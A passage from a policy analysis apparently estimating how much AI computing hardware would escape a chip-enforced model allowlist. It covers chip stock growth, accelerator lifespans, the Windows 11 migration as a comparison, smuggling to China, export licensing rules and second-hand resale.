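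The calculation assumes that every new device complies. Smuggled or exempt chips would add to the uncovered amount each year.

### Growth in data centres

In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when the H100 arrived just as ChatGPT and GPT-4 had created demand for it.

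These rates describe new chips, not the whole stock, and the two can differ. In 2025 the stock tripled while additions grew 2.7-fold, according to Epoch AI. But if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock ends up growing at that rate too, because recent chips come to dominate it. If no old chips break, their share n years after the rule begins is then

old share = 1 ÷ 2.5^n

This gives the existing hardware a 40% share of the total after one year, 16% after two and 6.4% after three. The estimates for mid-2026 give nearly the same one-year share. The world had about 32 million H100e then, and makers had sold about 7.1 million in the latest quarter. If sales kept growing by 26% a quarter, makers would add 52 million over the following year, and the original 32 million would be 38% of the total.

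The result is sensitive to the growth rate, which is uncertain. An earlier estimate from Epoch AI was 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1, over a period that began in 2022 and so included the surge of 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI notes that the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

| Yearly growth | Old share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Uncovered stock if the rule starts 3 years late |
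|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 67% | 44% | 30% | 3.4 times today's |
| 2-fold | 50% | 25% | 13% | 8 times |
| 2.5-fold | 40% | 16% | 6.4% | 15.6 times |
| 3.3-fold | 30% | 9% | 3% | 36 times |

The last two columns are reciprocals. Faster industry growth means that new chips outweigh the old ones sooner once a rule is in force, but also that more chips without the allowlist are installed if the rule is delayed.

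### Starting late

If design and negotiation took three years and computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, about 500 million H100e would be uncovered when the rule started, compared with 32 million in mid-2026. The old chips' share of the total would then shrink as quickly as under an earlier rule, but the total would be much larger. At today's size, a one-month delay adds about 8%, or 2.5 million H100e, which is roughly twice the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre.

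Growth may well slow before it produces 500 million H100e. Nvidia's B300 chip draws 1,400 watts and counts as about 2.5 H100e, so 500 million H100e of B300s would need about 280 gigawatts for the chips alone, more than half of the average electricity use of the United States. Later chips will be more efficient, but power companies would still struggle to keep up. At 1.5-fold annual growth, a three-year delay would still leave about 110 million H100e uncovered, more than three times the mid-2026 stock.

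A three-year delay would not be unusual. Petrie thought in 2024 that a firmware licence could be in use within a year, but no chipmaker appears to have released one. A check that needs new circuits would take longer than firmware, because chipmakers settle their designs well before production.

Replacement could take longer if the rule covered only new chip designs, because makers could go on selling old designs without the allowlist check. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia first shipped the H100 in late 2022 and was still selling chips of that generation in late 2025. The A100 also sold for about three years. Most buyers switch to new designs sooner, though. Blackwell chips made up about a third of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2025, and nearly 70% of its computing revenue in the next quarter. A rule for new designs would therefore miss far fewer chips if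 it took effect just before a new generation than just after one.

Delay matters most for chips that cannot be updated later to enforce the allowlist. Governments could reduce the number of such chips by asking makers to build in the necessary keys and protected memory immediately, while still negotiating the list. Chips sold in the meantime would not enforce the list when it took effect, but an update could make them do so.

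### What happened to Nvidia's earlier chips

A chip generation's share of total computing power can fall sharply even as the computing power it provides grows. In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much computing power each generation of Nvidia's data-centre chips still provided, after subtracting chips that had probably failed. The Ampere generation, which includes the A100, fell from 87% of the total at the end of 2022 to 21% two years later, while its computing power rose slightly, from 740 to 820 quintillion 16-bit operations per second.

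The share of the previous generation, Volta, fell even more steeply, from 95% in the third quarter of 2020 to 2% at the end of 2024, but Volta kept about four-fifths of its computing power.

This is only a partial test of the model, because Epoch AI calculated the amounts from Nvidia's revenue and an assumed lifespan rather than observing which chips were still running. Nvidia also kept selling A100s in 2023, which helped keep the Ampere amount up. That amount may be too high. It is equivalent to about 2.6 million A100s, but Epoch AI's later sales database counts only about a million sold in 2022 and 2023, including the version for China. Sales in 2020 and 2021 would explain some of the difference but probably not all of it. The fall in share is more reliable, because it follows mainly from the very large sales of H100s.

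### How long accelerators last

For these estimates, Epoch AI assumed that chips last five years on average, with a standard deviation of a year and a half. The assumption is a compromise between two very different sets of failure data. Ostrouchov and colleagues (2017) followed a cluster of 18,688 Nvidia Titan GPUs for six years and found an average of 2.9 years between failures for each GPU. Grattafiori and colleagues (2024), who trained Meta's Llama 3.1 model, reported 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days on 16,384 H100s:

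average time between failures = (16,384 × 54 days) ÷ 268 ≈ 3,300 days, or about 9 years

The chips probably last longer than these two averages, because a failure can be a fault that a restart or repair fixes. But 54 days of data from nearly new hardware are weak evidence of how chips behave in their sixth year.

Chip failures have removed little capacity so far. Epoch AI estimated that by early 2025 they had removed 7% of the computing power Nvidia had sold, or 27% on pessimistic assumptions. Few chips have had time to wear out, because a stock that grows 2.5-fold a year has an average age of only about 13 months.

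Once a rule stops sales of uncovered chips, the remaining ones age and failures begin to matter. The table applies Epoch AI's assumed lifespans to the mid-2026 stock, with steady 2.5-fold growth before and after the rule. The last column stops at three years because such fast growth is unlikely to last much longer.

| Years after the rule | Old chips still working | Uncovered H100e | Share of all working chips |
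|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 32 million | 100% |
| 1 | 96% | 31 million | 38% |
| 2 | 88% | 28 million | 14% |
| 3 | 73% | 23 million | 5% |
| 5 | 29% | 9 million | – |
| 7 | 4% | 1.2 million | – |

These figures depend heavily on the chips' average life. Three years after the rule, about a third of the old chips would still work if that average were three years, and nearly all would if it were nine.

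Companies' accounting assumptions about how long servers last vary and are disputed. Large cloud companies generally spread the cost of a server over five or six years. In 2025 Amazon shortened the life it assumes for some of its servers from six years to five because of the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half. The investor Michael Burry argued later that year that two to three years would be more realistic, which would reduce the companies' reported profits. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan at three to six years.

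Much of this dispute is about when a chip stops earning enough to justify its cost. An A100 with no remaining value in a company's accounts can still run an unapproved model. A regulator may be able to use a short accounting life to predict when chips will leave the large cloud companies, but not whether anyone will destroy them.

Owners might also replace working chips because newer ones are better value. The GB300 delivered about 2.3 times as much computing performance per dollar as the H100 and H200 in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. But H100 owners have already paid for their chips, so the relevant costs are power and space. A B300 provides about 2.3 times as much computing performance per watt as an A100, but only about 1.3 times as much as an H100, based on the power ratings in Epoch AI's sales database. A company with no spare electricity would therefore have a good reason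 to replace its A100s and a weaker one to replace its H100s.

A shortage of computing power would slow replacement, because higher prices would make it worthwhile to keep old chips running. Many would then probably stay in use until they failed. Epoch AI expects a shortage soon if current trends continue, especially for agents that handle long documents and conversations.

### Old chips in agent work and training

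Old chips' share of the total falls faster when measured by capacity to run agents than by raw computing power. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that agent capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. The chips from the start of that year therefore provided about 38% of the computing power at the end of it, but only about 22% of the agent capacity.

The difference comes mainly from memory and the links between chips, because an agent's cache grows with every step. A SemiAnalysis benchmark reproduces this growth by replaying real coding sessions. Most of each request comes from the cache, so the result depends on the cache's size and how fast machines can exchange it, as well as on the chip's arithmetic. Newer systems have improved most in memory and links.

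Estimates of the advantage vary. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* that the GB300 did about 20 times as well as Hopper chips on an Artificial Analysis benchmark, compared with eight times on Epoch AI's index. But the GB300 performed well below the index in Epoch AI's own test, so the 4.6-fold figure could be somewhat too high.

If agent capacity grew 4.6-fold for a second year, the original chips' share would fall to about 5%, compared with 15% when measured by raw computing power. That may not happen, because the year Epoch AI measured included much of the switch from Hopper to Blackwell, and a repeat would depend on how much better Nvidia's Rubin chips are than Blackwell.

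Newer chips don't reduce what the old ones can do. A server that runs ten agents today can still run ten after someone else installs a GB300. Its capacity may even grow with programs, described by SemiAnalysis, that move part of the cache from the chip's own memory to ordinary memory or a drive. But the finding does make delay look worse, because if agent capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, waiting one year would multiply uncovered agent capacity by 4.6 instead of 2.5.

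Old hardware falls behind most clearly in training. Epoch AI finds the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Colossus 1 held the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100 equivalents, about 8% of what Colossus 2 has now.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computation used to train the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, mainly because developers used larger supercomputers. If that continued, a cluster that could train a leading model in three months would need about 17 years to train a leading model released three years later. Chips the allowlist didn't reach would therefore soon be of little use for training leading models, even if they all still worked. They would remain useful for running existing models.

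### Consumer devices with steady sales

Phones and PCs sell in roughly the same numbers each year, so old devices don't disappear into a rapidly growing total. Coverage depends on how quickly people stop using them. A simple assumption is that the same fraction of old devices goes out of use every year, whatever their age. The uncovered share after t years is then

uncovered share = e^(−t ÷ average life)

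With an average life of five years, 95% coverage takes 5 × ln 20, or about 15 years. If every device instead lasted exactly five years, the uncovered share would fall by 20 percentage points a year and reach zero after five.

| Years after the rule | Coverage if a constant fraction leaves use each year | Coverage if every device lasts exactly five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 40% |
| 5 | 63% | 100% |
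| 10 | 86% | 100% |
| 15 | 95% | 100% |

The average life is the same in both cases. The ten-year difference comes entirely from devices that people keep much longer than average. If lifespans followed the spread Epoch AI assumes for data-centre chips, coverage would reach 95% in about six years.

Many old gaming cards may still be in use. The GTX 1650, a 2019 design, is still common among Steam users, but this is weak evidence because Nvidia kept selling it for several years, so some of those cards are much newer than the design.

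When sales are steady, a device's average life equals the number in use divided by yearly sales. For desktop graphics cards, with 150 million in use and average sales of 36 million a year, that is about 4.2 years. Sales have been rising, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher. PCs last about five to six years. Many people replace a phone after three or four years, but they often sell it or give it to a relative, so the phone itself lasts longer.

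| Devices | Average life | Time to 95% coverage, constant fraction | Time to 95% coverage, fixed life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop graphics cards | 4–5 years | 12–15 years | 4–5 years |
| PCs | 5–6 years | 15–18 years | 5–6 years |
| Phones | 4–5 years (largely a guess) | 12–15 years | 4–5 years |

Even at 95% coverage, about 22 million of the roughly 450 million PCs with at least 16 GB of memory in mid-2026 would remain uncovered, as would about 225,000 of the 4.5 million gaming cards with 24 GB or more.

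The memory shortage of 2026 slows replacement, though not by much unless it lasts. If there are 1.4 billion PCs in use, yearly sales of 250 million imply an average life of 5.6 years. If sales stayed at the roughly 225 million expected for 2026, the average life would rise to 6.2 years and the time to 95% coverage from about 17 years to 19. A single bad year would postpone the replacement of only about 26 million PCs, or less than 2% of those in use.

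The decline may be getting worse. PC shipments in the third quarter were 20% lower than a year earlier, and GRYOnline.pl's *Windows 10 nie chce umrzeć* reports a 27% fall in Microsoft's revenue from PC makers. The comparison with a year earlier overstates the decline a little, because many people were buying new PCs then as support for Windows 10 ended. A shortage before the rule takes effect also helps the regulator, because makers sell fewer uncovered devices while it lasts.

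### Windows 11 as a test

Microsoft has recently tried to move the world's PCs to Windows 11, which it announced in June 2021 and released that October. Windows 11 officially requires secure boot, a fairly recent processor and a TPM 2.0, the security chip that records what a PC loads as it starts. Free support for Windows 10 ended on 14 October 2025. At that point, about 400 million PCs could not meet the Windows 11 requirements, according to Okemwa, in *HP’s Windows 10 holdouts show just how hard Microsoft’s Windows 11 upgrade*.

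The 400 million figure provides a rough check on the two replacement curves. The processor requirement excluded most PCs from before 2018, so the excluded machines were typically at least seven and a half years old when support ended. If a constant fraction of PCs goes out of use each year and the average life is five to six years, 22% to 29% of all PCs should have been that old. If every PC lasted exactly five or six years, none would have been. The 400 million PCs were 27% to 32% of the 1.25 to 1.5 billion in use.

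This supports the slower curve and suggests that PCs may last slightly longer than it assumes. The evidence is inexact because the 400 million figure is an estimate and may include PCs that people rarely switch on.

Many Windows 10 users could upgrade with a free download instead of replacing their PC, so Windows 10's share can fall faster than the hardware is replaced. StatCounter, which measures visits to websites, put Windows 10 at 61.8% of desktops and rising about a year before support ended, according to heise online's *WIndows 10*. Its share had fallen to 42.7% by November 2025, as TechRadar's *Windows 11 still can't topple its older sibling* reports, and to 26.3% by early 2026, according to Jacobs's *Windows 11 hits 72% share as Windows 10 fades*.

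New computer purchases can't explain most of the jump in Windows 11's share, although Tom's Hardware's *Windows 11 continues gaining traction, nears 75% market share* suggests they may be the cause. The share of older versions fell by 16 percentage points, or more than 200 million PCs, and makers ship only about 80 million in four months. The rest of the change must be due to software upgrades or errors in the data, which come from a limited number of websites.

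Other measures give quite different results:

- **Business PCs.** In July 2026, 16.9% still ran Windows 10, a figure also reported by Hale (2026), in *Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs*. According to 黑白 (2026), in *微软用尽招数 Win10用户就不升级！还有人彻底裸奔运行*, it comes from Lansweeper, a company that scans its customers' hardware, and was about 50% in early 2025.
- **HP's customers.** The PC maker told investors in May 2026 that roughly 30% of its installed base still ran Windows 10, according to Windows Latest's *HP admits 30% of PCs still run Windows 10, rejecting Windows 11* (2026).
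- **German households.** About 48% of their PCs, or 21 million, still ran Windows 10 in January 2026, according to Windows Latest's *Windows 10's extended support ends in eight month* (2026). Among Steam's users, the share was 27.5% a month earlier.

Nearly five years after Windows 11 came out, between a sixth and a third of PCs had probably not switched to it. Businesses upgraded quickly near the deadline, perhaps because they have staff to manage updates. Households seem to have been slower, and they own most of the gaming cards and many of the PCs that an allowlist would have to reach.

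An allowlist that needed new hardware would probably spread more slowly than Windows 11 did. Microsoft had required most new Windows PCs to include a TPM 2.0 since 2016, five years before it announced Windows 11, so many owners already had what they needed. Moving to Windows 11 also gave them continued security updates. Some still stayed on Windows 10, although the average Windows 10 PC in Lansweeper's data has nearly three times as many known security flaws as the average Windows 11 PC.

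Windows 11's share also overstates how many PCs have the required hardware. Jacobs reports that people can install Windows 11 without a TPM 2.0 by changing a few settings or using modified installation files, although Microsoft is gradually blocking these workarounds. Other people have switched to macOS or Linux, which a model check built into Windows would not cover.

Microsoft has also extended its deadline. Owners could at first get extended security updates until October 2026, and Microsoft has since prolonged them to October 2027. Most of the business PCs still on Windows 10 appear to have this extended support. A government that set a date for PCs the allowlist doesn't reach to stop working would face stronger pressure than Microsoft to postpone it, because a Windows 10 PC keeps running after its support ends.

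## Smuggling, licensed exports and second-hand sales

Smuggling alone does not disable an allowlist that a chip enforces in its own hardware. The chips smuggled so far would escape the rule because their makers never built in a model check. By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought the equivalent of several hundred thousand H100s into China. That trade moves uncovered chips to places where regulators can't easily reach them, but does not increase the number of uncovered chips worldwide.

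### How smuggling widens the gap

If Nvidia built a model check into every new accelerator and protected it with signed firmware, a chip smuggled into Shenzhen would block the same models as one sold legally in Texas. If the chip also needed regular licences, as in Petrie's design, a smuggled one would be worth less because it would stop working when its last licence ran out. The buyer could still try to break the protection, and would have plenty of time to do so without an inspector nearby.

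For older chips, the owner and the location matter much more, because updates and registration depend on the owner's cooperation. A large American cloud company would probably install licensing firmware on an H100, but a broker in China who acquired the chip almost certainly would not. Nvidia would also lose its commercial leverage. As ChinaTalk points out, Nvidia would not service a cluster of smuggled chips, so it couldn't make an update a condition of support.

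A government might also exempt some buyers from the check, such as its armed forces, its research laboratories or companies that constantly retrain recommendation models. People who wanted to run unapproved models would want the chips sold under these exemptions, and some would probably get them through diversion, the movement of a chip from its declared buyer or country to another against export rules.

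Diversion can also defeat controls that work only at a known site, such as network taps and inspections. Nvidia's location software could help reveal that a chip had gone missing, but only if the owner had been running it.

### How many chips have reached China

The most thorough public estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of all the AI computing power in China, about 3% of the world's, and similar to what xAI had at the time. At the top of the range, smuggling would have supplied most of China's AI computing power. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered the country.

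Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways, by tracking chips as they leave legitimate supply chains and by examining the market for them inside China.

The diversion method begins with a database of public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI reduces this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, and then scales it up for cases nobody has uncovered:

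smuggled computing power ≈ (alleged amount × share that is accurate and reached China) ÷ share detected

The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up about 90% of the alleged amount. Epoch AI assumes that China received between half and all of the alleged Supermicro shipments, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It also assumes that reports are about 80% accurate. Taking the middle of each range leaves roughly 150,000 H100e to divide by the detection rate.

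The estimate depends more on that rate, the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have found, than on any other input. If they have found 10%, the total is 1.5 million H100e. At 25%, Epoch AI's middle assumption, it is 600,000, and at 80% it is about 190,000. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

There is little direct evidence for any particular detection rate. Epoch AI bases the 25% figure partly on tax evasion, where about a quarter of cases are detected, and corporate fraud, where about a third are. It expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier sales. The upper end of the range is also unclear, since the main text gives 80% and a note gives 60%.

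The resale method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, and that a typical seller handles between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It also assumes that about 82% of chips pass through middlemen, so it adds an allowance for companies that arrange their own imports. The resulting estimate is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

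The two results are close, but this only modestly supports either one, because both ranges are so wide that they would overlap even if one method were badly wrong. Some of the evidence may also describe the same chips, since Supermicro servers were popular on the Chinese black market. Epoch AI averages the two simulations and gives more weight to diversion, where indictments provide specific quantities.

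### Earlier estimates

Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated how many chips were smuggled in 2024, and ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025. The table gives each estimate in H100 equivalents (H100e), with 90% intervals in brackets. The CNAS figures use Epoch AI's conversion.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
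| ChinaTalk | 140,000, taken from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates differ more in computing power than in the number of chips because they are based on different mixes of chip models. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and assumed that about a third were A100s. ChinaTalk counted each of those chips as one H100e. Epoch AI estimates 466,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 combined, not far above the 378,000 it gets from adding the earlier estimates. But it assumes that about half of the 2025 chips were Blackwells, each equal to about 2.5 H100e.

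None of these estimates is independent of the others. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS. A single new case can also change the results substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro charges became public.

### The main cases

American prosecutors have charged several people connected with Supermicro, a server maker, including its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw. They allege that the defendants sold about $2.5 billion of Nvidia-based servers to a front company that passed them on to China. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, the buyer was OBON, a Bangkok company. Epoch AI estimates that the alleged sales included about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. The indictment alleges that most of OBON's orders went to China, but it explicitly places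 only $510 million of the servers there. The charges were unproven when Epoch AI made its estimate.

The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is less direct. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's inspections found servers and racks equivalent to only about 86,000. The other 50,000 might be in China, or some might be in places Nvidia did not inspect. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, also found that the company's complicated ownership may lead back to China.

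Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the allegation that it diverted chips is unproven. The Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*, and the Justice Department is leading an investigation. Commerce also listed six related entities, according to Kanchwala's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

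Operation Gatekeeper is much smaller but has led to guilty pleas. The Justice Department announced the case in December 2025, after the Texas company Hao Global and its owner had admitted smuggling. Prosecutors valued the chips that the network exported, or tried to export, at $160 million or more. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI believes that 1,776 H100s reached China, and it counts only those. At $30,700 each, they would be worth about $55 million, so the headline value of a case can greatly exceed the value of the chips that arrived.

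Restricted chips are also traded in small quantities. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth a total of $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. These amounts barely affect the national total, but small buyers still matter for an allowlist because a university laboratory with eight such chips can run a large open-weight model.

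### Nvidia's reply

At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang acknowledged that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Huang attributed this to a long supply chain in which the chips pass through several companies, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but had stopped selling to the company after some inspections were blocked.

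In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) says he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. He also lists new measures, including a chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls, and argues that no company can stop smuggling alone.

Critics think Nvidia missed obvious warnings. Officials told Bloomberg that OBON's purchases would have needed about 100 megawatts of data-centre space, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres operating. Nvidia's answer, quoted by Engadget, is that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity, not a red flag. That is fair for some young cloud companies, which often order chips before they have a building, but it would be more persuasive if Nvidia had later checked that OBON's building existed.

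Epoch AI reports that smuggled hardware can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Few people would pay that much if a local chip did the job as well, so the prices are evidence against Nvidia's further argument that Huawei's progress means Chinese buyers don't need smuggled chips.

### What China has bought legally

Legal imports have brought in a similar amount of computing power. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers have bought the equivalent of about 460,000 H100s from American companies (range 395,000 to 570,000). Nearly half of that came from about 1.5 million H20s, a chip Nvidia made for China after the United States tightened its export rules in 2023. The H20 has only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed, but its memory is still fast, so ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running models.

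From December 2025 to May 2026, the Commerce Department approved 879,868 advanced chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million requested, which could soon have made legal sales much larger. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published these figures on 19 November 2026 in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The chips were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. An H200 counts as one H100e and an MI325X as about 1.3, so the approvals covered roughly a million H100e, more than the middle estimate for everything smuggled through 2025.

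Few of these chips seem to have arrived. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) lists approvals of 150,000 chips each for Tencent and ByteDance, split equally between Nvidia and AMD, and reports that the orders were marked as not shipped. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, a Commerce official told the committee in July that deliveries had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

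For a regulator, one advantage of licensed exports over smuggling is that the sales can carry conditions. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the government reviews such exports case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive, and require the buyer to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. A future licence could also require an allowlist check.

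Chinese buyers might not accept that. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China itself restricted the imports. But refusing licences may push buyers towards smugglers, in which case the chips arrive anyway, without conditions or records. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of AI chips entered China illegally during the roughly three months when the United States had blocked the H20.

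### The November 2026 export rule

Chinese companies can rent roughly a million H100-equivalents (H100e) abroad, which is more than ChinaTalk's estimate for smuggled, legally imported or domestic chips, but this is the least certain of the four figures.

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a rule requiring exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. A separate requirement covers the United Arab Emirates, according to Holland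 & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The other main provision applies to data centres anywhere. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give a company with headquarters in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This unit is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 it is

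1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

so the threshold is about 760 H100s. That would restrict the training of large models much more than their use. At 8 bits, GLM-5.2 needs about 750 GB for its weights, so a dozen H100s could hold it with some room for conversations, and 760 could hold about 60 copies.

The rule could help an allowlist because it applies to chips after their sale, although it does not restrict which models they run. A foreign data centre that later starts providing that much computing power to a Chinese company needs authorisation even for chips it already has, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, and suppliers have to keep records of how data centres check their customers. Those records would be a good start for a register of chips outside the United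 States.

Governments in the region may collect similar information themselves. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

### Location tracking in Congress

The chip-tracking bill, the Chip Security Act, had not become law by early December 2026. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. It is one of three chip-security bills that the Senate may include in the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

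The defence bill nearly always passes, so the act's chances depend mainly on whether negotiators include it. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, head of The Alliance for Secure AI, gives up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures will pass. His group campaigns on AI risks, so he may be somewhat optimistic.

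The committee's version leaves most of the details to the Commerce Department, which could choose among location signals, inspections and other methods. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text requires only "periodic" inspections, and an owner who knows the date can move chips out of sight and back. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sensible, and nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for the same reason.

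Rehman also criticises the deadline, which would give Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Until the requirement began, chips could be exported without a tracking mechanism. If the stock of AI chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, makers will sell more computing power in that year than in all previous years together.

### The leakage floor

Coverage improves as new chips enter use, but only if the new chips comply. Suppose a fraction f of each year's new computing power escapes the rule, the total stock grows g-fold a year, and no chips break. After n years,

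uncovered share = f + (1 − f) ÷ g^n

The last term shrinks towards zero as old chips become a smaller part of the total, so the uncovered share falls towards f but never below it. If 3% of new chips escape the rule, that share will eventually be about 3%.

The amount of uncovered hardware can rise while its share falls, because 3% of a growing market is a growing number of chips. The table starts from 32 million H100e, assumes 2.5-fold growth and subtracts old chips that fail, using the same lifespans as the replacement estimates.

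| New chips that escape | Uncovered H100e after 3 years | Share after 3 years | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 million | 5% | 0% |
| 1% | 28 million | 6% | 1% |
| 3% | 37 million | 8% | 3% |
| 10% | 70 million | 14% | 10% |

With no leakage, failures reduce the uncovered stock by 9 million H100e in three years. A leak of about 2% of sales would replace that loss. While sales grew 2.5-fold a year, the authorities would have to cut the fraction that escapes by 60% every year to keep the total leaked each year from growing.

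Smuggling to China gives some idea of how large a leak might be. Epoch AI estimates that 480,000 H100e were smuggled there in 2025, when makers added about 13 million H100e to the world's stock. The smuggled share was therefore about 3.6% of the amount added, with an interval from 1.4% to about 10%.

That rate would not apply directly to an allowlist, because a smuggled chip with a working check would still enforce it. The leak would consist of chips without a working check: those made for exempt buyers, those whose protection someone has broken, and those from makers outside the scheme, possibly including Chinese ones. Suppose 10% of new chips were exempt and 3.6% of these were diverted. The uncovered share would approach 10%, but only 0.36% of new chips would end up with unknown owners. A narrow exemption would therefore limit the leak more than better policing of a broad one.

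Consumer devices have the same floor, but their sales are roughly flat, so the number of uncovered devices would level off instead of growing. A 3% leak among 4.5 million gaming cards with at least 24 GB of memory would leave about 135,000 cards uncovered.

### Retired data-centre chips

Many of the accelerators that large cloud companies replace will still work. Specialist firms already buy used servers, erase their storage and resell them whole or in parts. Nobody appears to publish a count of the AI chips resold this way.

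Second-hand sales could easily become as large as smuggling. If the owners of the roughly one million A100s retired them over three years and sold half, buyers would get about 170,000 a year, compared with the 280,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China in 2025. The 5 million Hopper chips would follow, and if only a tenth of them were resold, that would be 500,000 chips, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate of all those smuggled in 2024 and 2025.

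Most second-hand sales would be legal. American export rules also apply to used chips, so a dealer may need a licence to send an old A100 abroad. But a sale between two companies in the United States is not an export, and the Chip Security Act wouldn't cover it either. After two or three such sales, the maker's records would no longer show who had the chip.

How useful a retired chip is to a small buyer depends on its form. Some A100s and H100s are ordinary expansion cards that fit many servers and some desktop computers. Most others are modules that need a special board, which usually holds eight chips and needs several kilowatts of power and a lot of cooling. Nvidia's GB300 racks are even harder to reuse, because they join 72 GPUs into one liquid-cooled machine that draws more than 120 kilowatts. Another data centre could run one, but a hobbyist couldn't run one at home.

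Retirement is also a convenient time to bring old chips under the rule. The sellers are mostly large companies that want to stay on good terms with regulators and Nvidia, and they have already taken the chips out of service. A government could require sellers to install licensing firmware on every Hopper or Blackwell chip before selling it, and rollback protection would prevent buyers from restoring the old firmware.

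This would work less well for the A100, which lacks remote attestation. Owners could destroy those chips instead, which would be fairly cheap by then. At $5,000 each, destroying 500,000 retired A100s would cost their owners $2.5 billion in lost sales, about the value of the servers in the Supermicro case.

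## What the uncovered hardware adds up to and what it could do

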